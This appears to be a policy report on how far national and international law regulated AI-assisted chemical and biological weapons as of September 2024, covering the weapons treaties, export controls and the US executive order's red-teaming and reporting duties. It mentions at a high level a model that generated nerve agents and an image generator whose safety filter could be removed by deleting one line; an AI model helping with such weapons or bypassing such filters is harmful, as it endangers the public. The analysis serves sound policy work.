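# National regulation of AI-enabled chemical and biological weapons risk as of September 2024

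## What would count as comprehensive rules on AI-enabled chemical and biological weapons?

Chemical weapons injure or kill with toxic substances. Biological weapons use living agents, such as bacteria and viruses, or toxins that organisms produce. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban these weapons. In recent years, scientists and governments have begun to worry that AI systems could help someone design, make, acquire or release them. The term "AI-enabled chemical and biological threats" refers to that kind of help. Laws and policy papers often cover the subject under the wider category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers.

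As of September 2024, no country had comprehensive rules against the use of AI to make or use chemical and biological weapons. Nor had any international body begun a new arms control arrangement for the problem, meaning an agreement or standing regime among states that limits weapons or the means of making them. The first claim depends heavily on the word "comprehensive", because several governments had adopted rules that addressed parts of the problem, but none had rules that covered all of it. Researchers in bioterrorism and health intelligence made a milder claim in Stuff (2024), a South African technology outlet. They thought the implications for chemical and biological weapons were still uncertain, but had no doubt that regulation was lagging behind the technology.

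### Two kinds of AI system

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The best known are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. People worry mostly about the knowledge these models can provide, because a chatbot can gather scattered information, explain it to a beginner and help when an experiment goes wrong.

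Biological design tools are narrower models, trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological structures. Examples include AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. Similar tools in chemistry propose new molecules or predict their properties, and researchers use them to look for medicines. All of these tools are dual-use, meaning that they have both peaceful and weapons applications. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 experiment that combined a model that generates molecules with one that predicts toxicity. The combination generated known nerve agents and new compounds that it predicted to be just as toxic.

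The two kinds of system differ greatly in size and training cost. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly has about 1.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and cost about $63 million to train. RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding tool, has 130 million parameters and took four weeks to train on eight chips. Moulange and colleagues put the cost of that training at about $10,000.

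A few large companies, most of them American, make the leading general-purpose models, and a regulator can easily find them. Design tools come from university laboratories and start-ups all over the world. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, reports a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Design tools also tend to be more open, because academic biologists routinely publish their code and models so that other scientists can check results. Of the 57 leading tools that the review examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Among the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open.

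Language models and design tools overlap. CNTR's *Technological Implications of AI in Biorisk* (2024), from a German arms control research group, describes language models that learn from DNA or protein sequences and so become design tools. It also describes ChemCrow, a language-model agent that uses specialist software to work through chemistry tasks. A law that classified every system as one or the other would have trouble with these. The distinction is still useful because the dangers differ. On the account that CNTR follows, language models may increase the number of people able to cause harm, while future design tools may increase how much harm a single actor can do.

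### Where a rule could act

Governments can intervene by law at several points between the first dataset and a finished weapon, and the earliest is the training data. Biological design tools need specialised datasets, so a government could restrict the most sensitive ones, such as data on what makes a pathogen spread. Data are much harder to restrict once they are public. For chemistry, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) similarly suggests overseeing a narrow class of "advanced chemical models", which could include those trained on sensitive data that are not widely accessible.

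A law can require developers to report any training run above a set amount of computation, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). This is workable for the largest general-purpose models, which need hundreds or thousands of advanced chips, but it mostly misses design tools. The American executive order on AI of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, whereas RoseTTAFold, a popular and capable tool, took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰. Moulange and colleagues call this a gap of three orders of magnitude. Their own figures give a factor of about 270, which still supports their conclusion that the tool was far below the threshold.

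A law can require testing before a model is released. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system give harmful help. It is hard to know what to measure, and the researchers in Stuff complained that there was no consistent and widely followed way to assess a model's risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a realistic study of weapons assistance might itself violate national security law or the weapons treaties. Researchers therefore often test with harmless stand-ins, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. A testing rule also needs to specify what happens after a bad result, since a duty to test and report does not by itself stop a release.

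A developer probably has the most control over a model at release, when it can also lose that control permanently. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can check who its users are, refuse requests and close accounts. If it publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, it can do none of this for the copies. Safeguards inside the model do not help much either. Moulange and colleagues mention an image generator whose safety filter a user could disable by deleting one line of code. Export controls also may not help, because the US Department of Commerce exempts most software that its makers post publicly on the internet, and Moulange and colleagues found it unclear how the various American export rules applied to design tools at all.

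Controls can also apply to the purchase of materials, regardless of which AI system the buyer used, if any. *Revolution or Evolution* (Zarka, 2026) notes that weapons of mass destruction have traditionally required physical materials, specialised facilities and human expertise. A government can require sellers of made-to-order DNA to check both the sequence and the customer (synthesis screening), license dangerous chemicals, or control laboratory equipment. These controls still have to keep up with AI. Existing DNA screening compares orders with known pathogens, and CNTR reports that experts fear newly designed proteins could evade it.

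The last point is prosecution. The Biological Weapons Convention covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which the legal article *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reads as plainly including synthetic ones. The treaty also requires its members to prohibit such weapons domestically. Using a chatbot to help make a biological weapon does not exempt the maker. But prosecutors usually need a suspect and some evidence of intent, and a weapons offence that applies to the maker does not set out what an AI company must test or when it must withhold a model.

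### A working test

No official definition of "comprehensive" has come to light for this field. The five conditions below are therefore a working test devised for the purpose, and a reader may reasonably want to draw the line elsewhere. A country passes if its rules, taken together, meet all of them:

1. The rules are binding, and a public authority can enforce them.
2. They name chemical and biological misuse, or plainly cover it in general words.
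3. They cover both chemical and biological weapons.
4. They reach both general-purpose models and specialised design tools.
5. They connect to controls on the materials that a weapon needs.

Requiring rules to be binding excludes voluntary pledges, including the commitments that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in 2023. The second condition is deliberately lenient about wording. A general duty to prevent serious harm could meet it if the duty clearly extended to weapons. The rules must cover both weapon types because much of the policy discussion is about biology. CNTR concentrates largely on biological risks, and *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* draws on earlier proposals for biological models in its proposal for advanced chemical ones. The fourth condition is needed because a law written for $63 million models will not cover the $10,000 protein tool. The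 rules must also cover materials because a rule that covers only software omits the stage at which a design becomes a weapon.

There are decent arguments against requiring all of this. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) notes that pathogens and toxins can already cause widespread harm without AI, and recommends a range of measures that work whatever the source of the threat. On that view, a country with excellent controls on DNA and chemicals might be safer than one with an elaborate AI statute, even though the first would fail the test. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, advised the UK government to start with voluntary guidelines for developers of biological tools, because it believed nobody yet understood the risks, or the ways to reduce them, well enough to set the right scope for regulation. So a government could have a respectable reason for deliberately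 failing the test, which only establishes whether the rules existed.

The American executive order meets some of the conditions but not others. According to Convergence Analysis, a non-profit that researches catastrophic risks from AI, the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", its term for powerful general-purpose models with dangerous potential. The reports had to include the results of red-team tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

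That duty was binding on the companies and named a form of misuse, so it does well on the first two conditions, at least for biology. It falls short on the third because the reporting clause singles out biological weapons, although the order's definition of a covered model also mentions chemical ones. The result on the fourth is mixed. The order extended the duty to models trained mainly on biological sequences, but only above a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and the summary lists no equivalent threshold for chemical models. A separate part of the order addressed materials by telling agencies that fund life-sciences research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen, but this left out private buyers spending their own money. The reporting duty also didn't require a company to hold back a model that did badly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so even this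 partial coverage no longer applies.

### The survey of spring 2024

*2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape* (Cheng and McKernon, 2024), written for Convergence Analysis and published in May 2024, is the closest thing to a direct check of the claim. It compares AI regulation in the United States, the European Union and China, which were chosen because they had jurisdiction over nearly all the leading AI laboratories and infrastructure. The EU is not a nation, but it belongs in the comparison because its regulations bind its member states directly. For each topic, the report sets out the relevant legal text from each government and then gives Cheng and McKernon's assessment. One chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards.

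Cheng and McKernon give China a single sentence, stating that its three most important AI regulations contained no specific provisions on these hazards. They found none in the EU's AI Act either, only a passage noting that international approaches had identified CBRN risks as needing attention. They call this passage an article, but it is a recital, part of the explanatory preamble, which can guide interpretation but creates no duty by itself. The United States had by far the most material, with instructions to several departments to study the risks, develop tests and set up a framework for DNA screening. Cheng and McKernon judged these measures "largely non-binding and exploratory", and thought existing and near-future regulation in all three places wholly inadequate to the danger.

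Cheng and McKernon's reading of the main AI laws in three large jurisdictions is useful and points firmly towards the claim. But they looked for provisions that mention CBRN, and a law can cover weapons misuse without mentioning it, which is why the second condition of the test allows for general wording. Their entry on China rests on three AI regulations and does not cover Chinese law on pathogens, chemicals or exports. Their organisation also campaigns for stronger governance of AI, and they express more alarm than their evidence supports. They assert that AI could already demonstrably lower the barriers to making these weapons, but they also report two studies that found language models no more prone to misuse than ordinary internet search. This weakens the judgement that the rules were inadequate much more than the finding about what the rules contained.

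Evidence from three jurisdictions cannot establish that no country had comprehensive rules, and a survey published in May cannot account for changes made by September. The EU's AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which proposes a way of classifying AI laws across countries, warns that rapid change soon makes any static comparison out of date.

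Later surveys only partly fill the gap. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (October 2024) covers the same three jurisdictions and adds American state law. The 2025 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reviews what states did about AI in 2024, from the national to the multilateral level, beginning with military uses. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the subject. It has separate chapters on chemical and biological weapons, and its summary still refers to a need for regulation to prevent chemical misuse. On the international half of the claim, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote in October that biotechnology was advancing faster than the multilateral arrangements for biosecurity, which it considered outdated and short of power and resources. None of these is a country-by-country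 search for rules on AI-enabled chemical and biological weapons, and no such search from late 2024 has turned up. A claim about every country therefore has to rest on the legal texts themselves, including those of countries that Cheng and McKernon left out, such as the United Kingdom.

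## What did existing weapons law already forbid?

By September 2024, making a chemical or biological weapon, with or without AI, was already a crime in most countries. Two treaties and a UN Security Council resolution required governments to outlaw it, in terms broad enough to cover weapons nobody had yet invented. These laws applied much less to people who supply knowledge or software without meaning harm, a group that includes nearly every AI developer.

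### The two bans

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" ("prophylactic" means preventing disease, as vaccines do). The promise also covers equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of biological weapons in war, and the convention's text does not expressly forbid it. The members have since agreed at a review conference that any use would break the convention, because nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it.

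The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 forbids the use of chemical weapons and defines them broadly. In the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

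Both treaties use a version of what lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, which bans agents according to the purpose for which people hold them. Chlorine is the usual example. A water company can store it by the tonne, but *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the specialist blog The Trench, explains that chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to harm or kill. Quantity matters because people lie about their purposes. A laboratory that claims to study a toxin for medical reasons, but keeps far more than the study could need, would struggle to justify its stock under either treaty.

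The CWC's schedules list the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must check. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, any chemical intended for weapons purposes is a chemical weapon, whether or not it appears on a schedule. People often mistake the schedules for the ban itself.

Neither treaty therefore needed an amendment to cover agents designed with AI. If a chemist uses a model to find a new, unscheduled toxic molecule and makes it to hurt people, it is a chemical weapon as soon as it is made, because the CWC covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". Marc-Michael Blum reaches the same conclusion in his chapter on chemical weapons for Reinhold and colleagues, and adds that a state that develops chemical weapons violates the convention whether or not it uses AI.

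The definition covers chemicals, not predictions about them, so the 40,000 virtual molecules that a molecule-generating model produced in the 2022 experiment were not chemical weapons. But the legality of running the same software depends on why someone runs it, because a government that had run it for a weapons programme would have been developing chemical weapons.

New agents could also be harder to police, because inspectors would not find a newly invented molecule on any schedule. Blum expects that such chemicals could make it even harder to verify compliance and to prove who carried out an attack. (The BWC has no inspection system.) He also worries about the exception for law enforcement, since a state could disguise work on incapacitating agents as research into riot control or new medicines. The criterion prohibits such work, but it can be enforced only if someone discovers the real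 purpose.

### The duty to legislate at home

Treaties bind states, so imprisoning a person requires a national law. Article IV of the BWC requires each member to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities on its territory. Article VII of the CWC is more specific, requiring each member to forbid people and companies from doing anything the treaty forbids to states, to enact penal legislation to that effect, and to apply it to its own citizens abroad. The OPCW has explained that "penal" can mean criminal or administrative sanctions. Its checklist for legislators includes the treaty's ban on helping others, which makes it unlawful to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to break the rules.

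The BWC does not explicitly mention terrorists or other non-state actors (Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, 2021, *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety*). UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member, including states that never joined the treaties, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. States must control the production, use, storage, transport and export of the relevant materials, and penalize violations.

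The resolution's general wording could support controls on AI tools, but the committee that oversees it has shown little interest in the subject. Blum cites Thomas Wuchte, a former US coordinator for the resolution, who wanted the committee to consider extending trade controls to new technologies but found it reluctant even to discuss this.

Many states have not reported a full set of basic implementing laws either. As of August 2025, 166 of the 193 CWC members had reported adopting such laws, according to the OPCW (2025). Of these, 130 had laws covering all the measures that the OPCW checks first, and 36 had laws covering only some. The other 27 had yet to adopt legislation or to send in the information. Someone who poisoned or tried to poison people in those countries would presumably still face charges such as murder or attempted murder, but making a chemical weapon may not be a specific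 offence.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

The United States has separate statutes for chemical and biological weapons. Section 175 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, stockpile, transfer, acquire, retain or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". It also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, and the maximum sentence is life. A lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years, applies to anyone who knowingly possesses an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors can bring this charge without evidence that the person planned to use the agent as a weapon.

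Section 229 does the same for chemical weapons. It forbids anyone to knowingly develop, acquire, possess or use one, or to "assist or induce, in any way, any person" to do so. The Supreme Court narrowed the section in *Bond v. United States* (2014), when it refused to apply it to a woman who had tried to injure her husband's lover with irritant chemicals. The court thought Congress had not meant to turn an ordinary local assault into a chemical weapons case.

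British law has a similar pair of statutes. Under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, no person may "develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain" a biological agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 forbids people to use, develop, produce, possess or take part in transferring a chemical weapon, or to make military preparations intending to use one. The maximum sentence under both acts is life imprisonment. India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000 repeats the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word and applies to Indian citizens abroad. Many countries copy this definition, including its general-purpose criterion, so their courts can apply it to a new agent without new legislation.

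These offences mostly concern a physical thing, or an effort to obtain one, together with knowledge or a hostile purpose. American law has one offence that concerns information alone. Since 1999, Section 842(p) of the same title has made it a crime to teach someone to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about doing so. But the person sharing the information must intend it to further a federal crime of violence, or know that the particular recipient intends to use it that way. A chemistry lecturer who knows nothing of a student's terrorist plans therefore commits no offence under this section, and neither does an AI company that knows nothing of a user's plans.

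### Export controls and software

Export controls are more relevant to AI because they can apply to honest sellers and to non-physical items. As Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) explain in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, governments publish lists that define sensitive items by their technical characteristics, and require a licence to export them. The lists can include software and technology as well as goods. Governments also require licences for some unlisted items if they are intended for a forbidden end use or a restricted customer. These rules bind companies, universities and research institutes.

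For chemical and biological items, the most influential export control lists come from the Australia Group, an informal association of 42 states and the European Union. The lists have legal force only where governments adopt them, and many governments outside the group have. China and Russia are not members. The lists include dangerous pathogens and toxins, chemicals used to make weapons, and certain manufacturing equipment. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* adds that they cover the genetic elements of listed pathogens, including synthetic ones. A company in a member state therefore needs a licence to ship such DNA abroad, and in practice it must screen its orders to know when to apply for one.

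The control lists cover little software. Blum found that they controlled software only where it was specifically listed, in the parts on manufacturing equipment and toxic gas monitors, and that they did not mention AI. His description fits the list for chemical equipment, but the separate list for biological equipment also covers software made for automated DNA synthesisers and assemblers, if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. The United States added a matching entry to its own controls in October 2021.

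That entry probably doesn't cover most biological design tools, because it applies to software designed for a particular class of machine. A model that proposes new proteins produces a sequence, which the user can send to any DNA supplier or never make at all. On an ordinary reading, the entry doesn't cover such a model, although it could cover a design program sold as part of a synthesiser package.

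The lists also control "technology", meaning the specific know-how needed to develop or produce a listed item. A chatbot's answer to a foreign user could in principle contain such know-how, but the Australia Group exempts information in the public domain, and most of what a chatbot has learned from the open internet would presumably qualify. The exemption might not cover what a model learned from confidential industrial or military data. Export controls also do not cover a user in the same country as the supplier.

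The chair of the group's June 2024 meeting reported that members had discussed AI, DNA synthesis and automation, but the chair's statement announced no new control on AI. Blum recommended that EU states push for list entries on AI systems particularly relevant to developing new chemical agents or methods of dispersing them. He warned that members would need time to agree on the technical definitions and might still reject the proposal.

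The United States went further on its own in January 2025. It placed export controls on some laboratory equipment, partly because the machines produce biological data suitable for training AI models. That month it also announced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose weights are not published, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule did not cover open-weight models, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it.

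### Three cases

A man who asks a chatbot to help him poison a crowd commits an offence under American statutes once he takes a substantial step towards making the weapon, whether or not the chatbot's advice was any good. The position under British statutes is much the same. Merely asking a question is usually not an attempt, but the chat log would be good evidence of his intent.

A German case shows how little the source of instructions matters to the criminal charges. In 2018, police in Cologne arrested an Islamic State supporter who had made small amounts of the toxin ricin despite having no scientific training. He had received instructions from contacts on an online messaging service, and a court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in 2020. Blum notes that an AI system trained on internet data could in principle have given him similar instructions. The charges would have been the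 same if he had used a chatbot.

The managers of the company that released the chatbot knew that it could give useful answers about dangerous chemistry, but they did not want anyone to be harmed. The company has no agent, toxin or chemical and has not tried to obtain any, so the only plausible charge is assistance. Section 229 broadly covers assistance "in any way", but it requires the company to act knowingly, and a general awareness that some unknown customer might misuse the product is unlikely to be enough.

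The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* supports the same conclusion, although it was a civil case under a terrorism statute. The court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack simply by offering the group the same services as everyone else. The result could be different for an AI company whose staff learned that a particular user was building a weapon and kept helping him. American courts also treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as a form of knowledge. But neither rule requires a company to test its model before release, and a company that hasn't tested for dangerous capabilities will usually know less about them.

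Victims could sue, but they would have difficulty winning and collecting full damages. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* examines this problem for companies that sell DNA, and much of the reasoning also applies to AI developers. Courts are reluctant to hold a supplier responsible when someone else's deliberate crime is the immediate cause of the harm. Without official standards, it is also hard to establish what a careful company would have done. After a catastrophe, the damages would exceed what most companies could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker deterrent in the most serious cases.

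In the last case, a university researcher publishes the weights of a protein-design tool so that other scientists can check and reuse it. Her legal position is safer still. She has no relationship with the people who download the tool, so it is difficult to see whom she has knowingly helped. Export law does not stop her either, since published software normally falls under the public-domain exemption. If a list entry did cover the tool, she could post it publicly without a licence, even though emailing it privately to one foreign laboratory could require one.

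She would be guilty under weapons law only if she had built the tool for a weapons programme, or published it to help someone she knew was planning an attack. The same is true of the company, except that it must also follow export controls if it sells abroad, as any seller must.

### Was this enough?

There is a reasonable case that existing law was enough. The bans cover every agent and every method, they carry heavy sentences, and they don't require governments to predict which AI system will turn out to be dangerous. Blum notes that all EU member states already have laws against developing chemical and biological weapons. He advises the EU to prepare further AI rules but not adopt them until the risks are clearer, because rules written too early might miss the problem and then be hard to change. Existing law can also prevent attacks, as when the Cologne police caught a man before he could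 hurt anyone.

They could do that only because they found him in time, and the threat of prison does little to deter someone who is prepared to die. An AI developer may be able to prevent the harm much earlier, but the weapons statutes do not require it to try.

The CWC is good evidence against relying on prohibition alone, because it also requires governments to regulate the peaceful chemical industry. As the OPCW explains, Article VI obliges members to adopt national measures that ensure people use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes. Companies with no interest in making weapons must therefore report on certain chemicals and may have to admit inspectors. Weapons law already imposed preventive duties on innocent businesses, but it had not extended them to AI developers. One practical reason is that an inspector can count drums of a listed chemical far more easily than anyone can measure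 what someone could learn from a model.

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* makes a more ambitious argument, that states already had a duty to act. It argues that the "necessary measures" in Article IV of the BWC must evolve with the threat, so a state that ignores DNA screening today may be failing to comply. The paper expressly leaves aside the regulation of AI models, but the same reasoning could apply to them, because Article IV requires states to prevent biological weapons as well as prohibit them. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but the duty would be hard to enforce because Article IV does not specify which measures are necessary. Even a clear duty on the state would not bind a developer until the state passed its own law.

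Weapons law does well on three of the five conditions for comprehensive rules: it is binding, it plainly covers misuse, and it covers both chemical and biological weapons. It also provides some of the controls on materials. It fails the condition on AI systems because it generally applies to a chatbot or design tool only when someone intends to do harm with it, or when it falls under an export list written mostly for laboratory hardware.

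## What had the United States required of AI developers?

By September 2024, American AI developers had one binding duty that concerned weapons. Companies training the largest models had to report them to the government and share the results of certain safety tests, if they had run any, but they could still release a model that did badly on those tests.

The duty came from *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government that needs no vote in Congress. The provisions on weapons are a small part of the order, which takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register and also covers subjects as varied as visas and fake images.

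### Which models the order covered

Section 3(k) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The first example of such a task is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use a CBRN weapon.

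This definition treated chemical and biological weapons equally. A model met it even if it came with safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous questions.

The definition fits biological design tools poorly. RoseTTAFold, for instance, is far too small to meet it, and a tool that only predicts protein shapes is not useful in a wide range of contexts. The reference to non-experts also suits chatbots better than specialist tools. But the CBRN clause was only an example, so the government could have argued that other dangerous abilities counted too.

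### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing these models or showed an intent to. The companies had to describe their training plans and red-teaming, say who held the model weights, and explain how they protected the plans and weights from theft. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to disclose its location and computing power.

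A president can't usually regulate private companies by signing an order, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. This law lets the president demand information from industry to judge whether it can support the national defence. Wilfully ignoring such a demand is a crime, with a maximum fine of $10,000 and a maximum prison term of one year. The requirement was therefore legally binding, though the fine is trivial for a company that spends $100 million on a model.

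The red-teaming clause had two stages. Once the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had issued guidance on testing, companies would have to report how their models performed in tests based on it. Until then, they had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a short list of dangers. The list omitted chemical weapons but included helping non-state actors develop, acquire or use biological weapons, along with hacking, manipulation of events and self-replication.

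The order doesn't explain the omission. Its later section on CBRN threats has "a particular focus on biological weapons", so the drafters probably thought biology was the greater danger. The gap may not have mattered much, because NIST's guidance was likely to cover chemical weapons as well. But NIST had published only a draft by September 2024, so the interim list was still the relevant one.

The word "any" was a bigger weakness, because the order did not require companies to test whether their models could help with biological weapons. A company that had not run such tests could comply by reporting that it had no results. The leading developers ran them anyway, under their own policies.

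Section 4.2(b) set temporary thresholds, to apply until Commerce wrote its own. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or with more than 10²³ FLOP if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold covered a few models, including ESM3, a protein model that the American start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024. The company said training it took about 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the lower threshold applied only to biological sequence models, companies had to report on a specialised chemistry model only if its training exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and no chemistry model was close to that large.

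The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers. Those rules concerned models that could help with cyberattacks and did not address weapons.

### What only the agencies had to do

Most of the order's provisions on chemical and biological threats were instructions to federal agencies. The table sets the company reporting duty beside them.

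| Section | What it required | Who had to act | Weapons or threats named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) | Guidelines on safe development and red-teaming, and work on tests for dangerous capabilities | Commerce, through NIST | Biosecurity |
| 4.1(b) | Tools to check whether models produce dangerous outputs | Energy | Nuclear, biological, chemical |
| 4.2(a) | Reports on large models and computing clusters | Companies and cluster owners | Biological |
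| 4.4(a)(i) | A report on AI and CBRN threats, with recommendations for regulating models | Homeland Security | CBRN |
| 4.4(a)(ii) | A study of AI and biosecurity by the National Academies, which advise the government on science | Defense | Biological |
| 4.6 | A consultation and report on open-weight models | Commerce | None |
| 4.7 | Security reviews of federal data before release | All agencies | CBRN |

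AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reasonably classifies the order as applying mainly to government (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). Agencies have to carry out the president's instructions, but a Department of Defense study, for example, creates no duty for a private company. The order's provisions on synthetic DNA similarly worked through agencies and the researchers they fund.

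These instructions could have led to regulation later. Section 4.7 addressed a problem that few other governments had considered, which is that federal agencies hold a great deal of biological data that could be used to train a design tool. In July 2024, Commerce advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being, and recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. The National Academies published their study in March 2025, when the order was no longer in force.

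### What the agencies had produced by September 2024

The Department of Homeland Security finished its CBRN report in April 2024 and released it in June. Biden had asked for recommendations on regulating or overseeing the training, release and use of models, including requirements for safety tests. The department mostly recommended guidance. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the department proposed criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as sequences linked to toxicity, out of public databases that AI could train on. It also proposed a standard set of questions to put to language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", and identity checks on customers of high-risk tools and services.

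Several of the proposals would have filled gaps in the order. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) describes a call for federal guidance on biological design tools and on models built for biology or chemistry, including how their makers should release code and weights. The department also worried about cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers and might let someone make part of a weapon anonymously. But Nextgov noted that none of the findings was an enforceable mandate.

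In its report, six months after the order, the department listed the lack of an "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for AI research among its main challenges. It also thought that known limitations in American chemical and biological security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely.

Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office that wrote the report, did not see new regulation as the obvious answer. She preferred to use existing legal tools, such as intellectual property law, and to persuade scientific journals to control access to sensitive research. She told FedScoop that both the president and the head of her department had said AI regulation "may not be effective or helpful because it's reactive", and probably addressed yesterday's problem. This objection has some merit, because a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP can go out of date quickly.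 But a duty to test for dangerous capabilities before release need not be reactive, since the tests can change as models do.

In July 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, published the first draft of its guidance on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The guidance covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so it lacks the bias towards biology in the order's interim list. Under its seven objectives, developers should work out who might misuse a model and how, estimate its dangerous capabilities before they build it, protect it from theft, measure the risk of misuse, make sure they have managed that risk before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and tell the public what they are doing.

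All of this was voluntary, and much of it depended on the developer's judgement. For instance, each company would decide what level of risk was unacceptable and could weigh the model's benefits against the risk. The draft covered only foundation models and expressly left out risks from other types of AI, and so excluded most design tools.

The institute acknowledged that the testing would be hard. A model that does well in a simple test may be much less dangerous under realistic conditions than the result suggests, and the people who know most about making weapons often can't share what they know. An attacker may also need equipment and materials that no model can supply. In the draft, the institute accepted that existing controls on physical materials may affect the real risk substantially more than anything a model does. This is a fair argument against relying on model tests alone.

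On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would suggest safety improvements. The announcement doesn't mention any type of weapon. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. It was a real gain that government experts could now examine a model before the public had it, but they could not stop its release.

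### The proposed reporting rule

Commerce had first carried out the reporting duty through a one-off mandatory survey, which its Bureau of Industry and Security sent on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. On 11 September, the bureau proposed a permanent rule to replace the survey (Federal Register, 2024).

Under the proposal, a company would have to notify the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP or planned one in the next six months. The bureau would then send questions about training, security, ownership of the weights and red-teaming, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped training such models would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. The answers would be confidential, so the public would not learn which models had done badly.

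The proposed rule was meant to make reporting permanent, but its text omitted the lower threshold for biological models, the only group of specialised tools that the order had singled out. The accompanying explanation mentions the 10²³ figure once, where the bureau said it would cover those models in "a separate survey", for which it gave no date. The order's temporary threshold formally remained in place because Commerce had not yet finalised its own.

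The proposed rule would have let officials ask companies about chemical weapons. It repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which mentioned all CBRN weapons, and it allowed the bureau to ask about any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". But the rule's explanation listed only biological weapons when it described the test results that companies would have to provide.

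The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, so very few would have had to report. It noted that the minimum threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". A model could therefore be on sale to millions of people, and quite possibly able to help with a weapon, yet be too small to be reported. The rule was aimed at the next generation of models, which is defensible for a reporting system, but it did little about the models already available.

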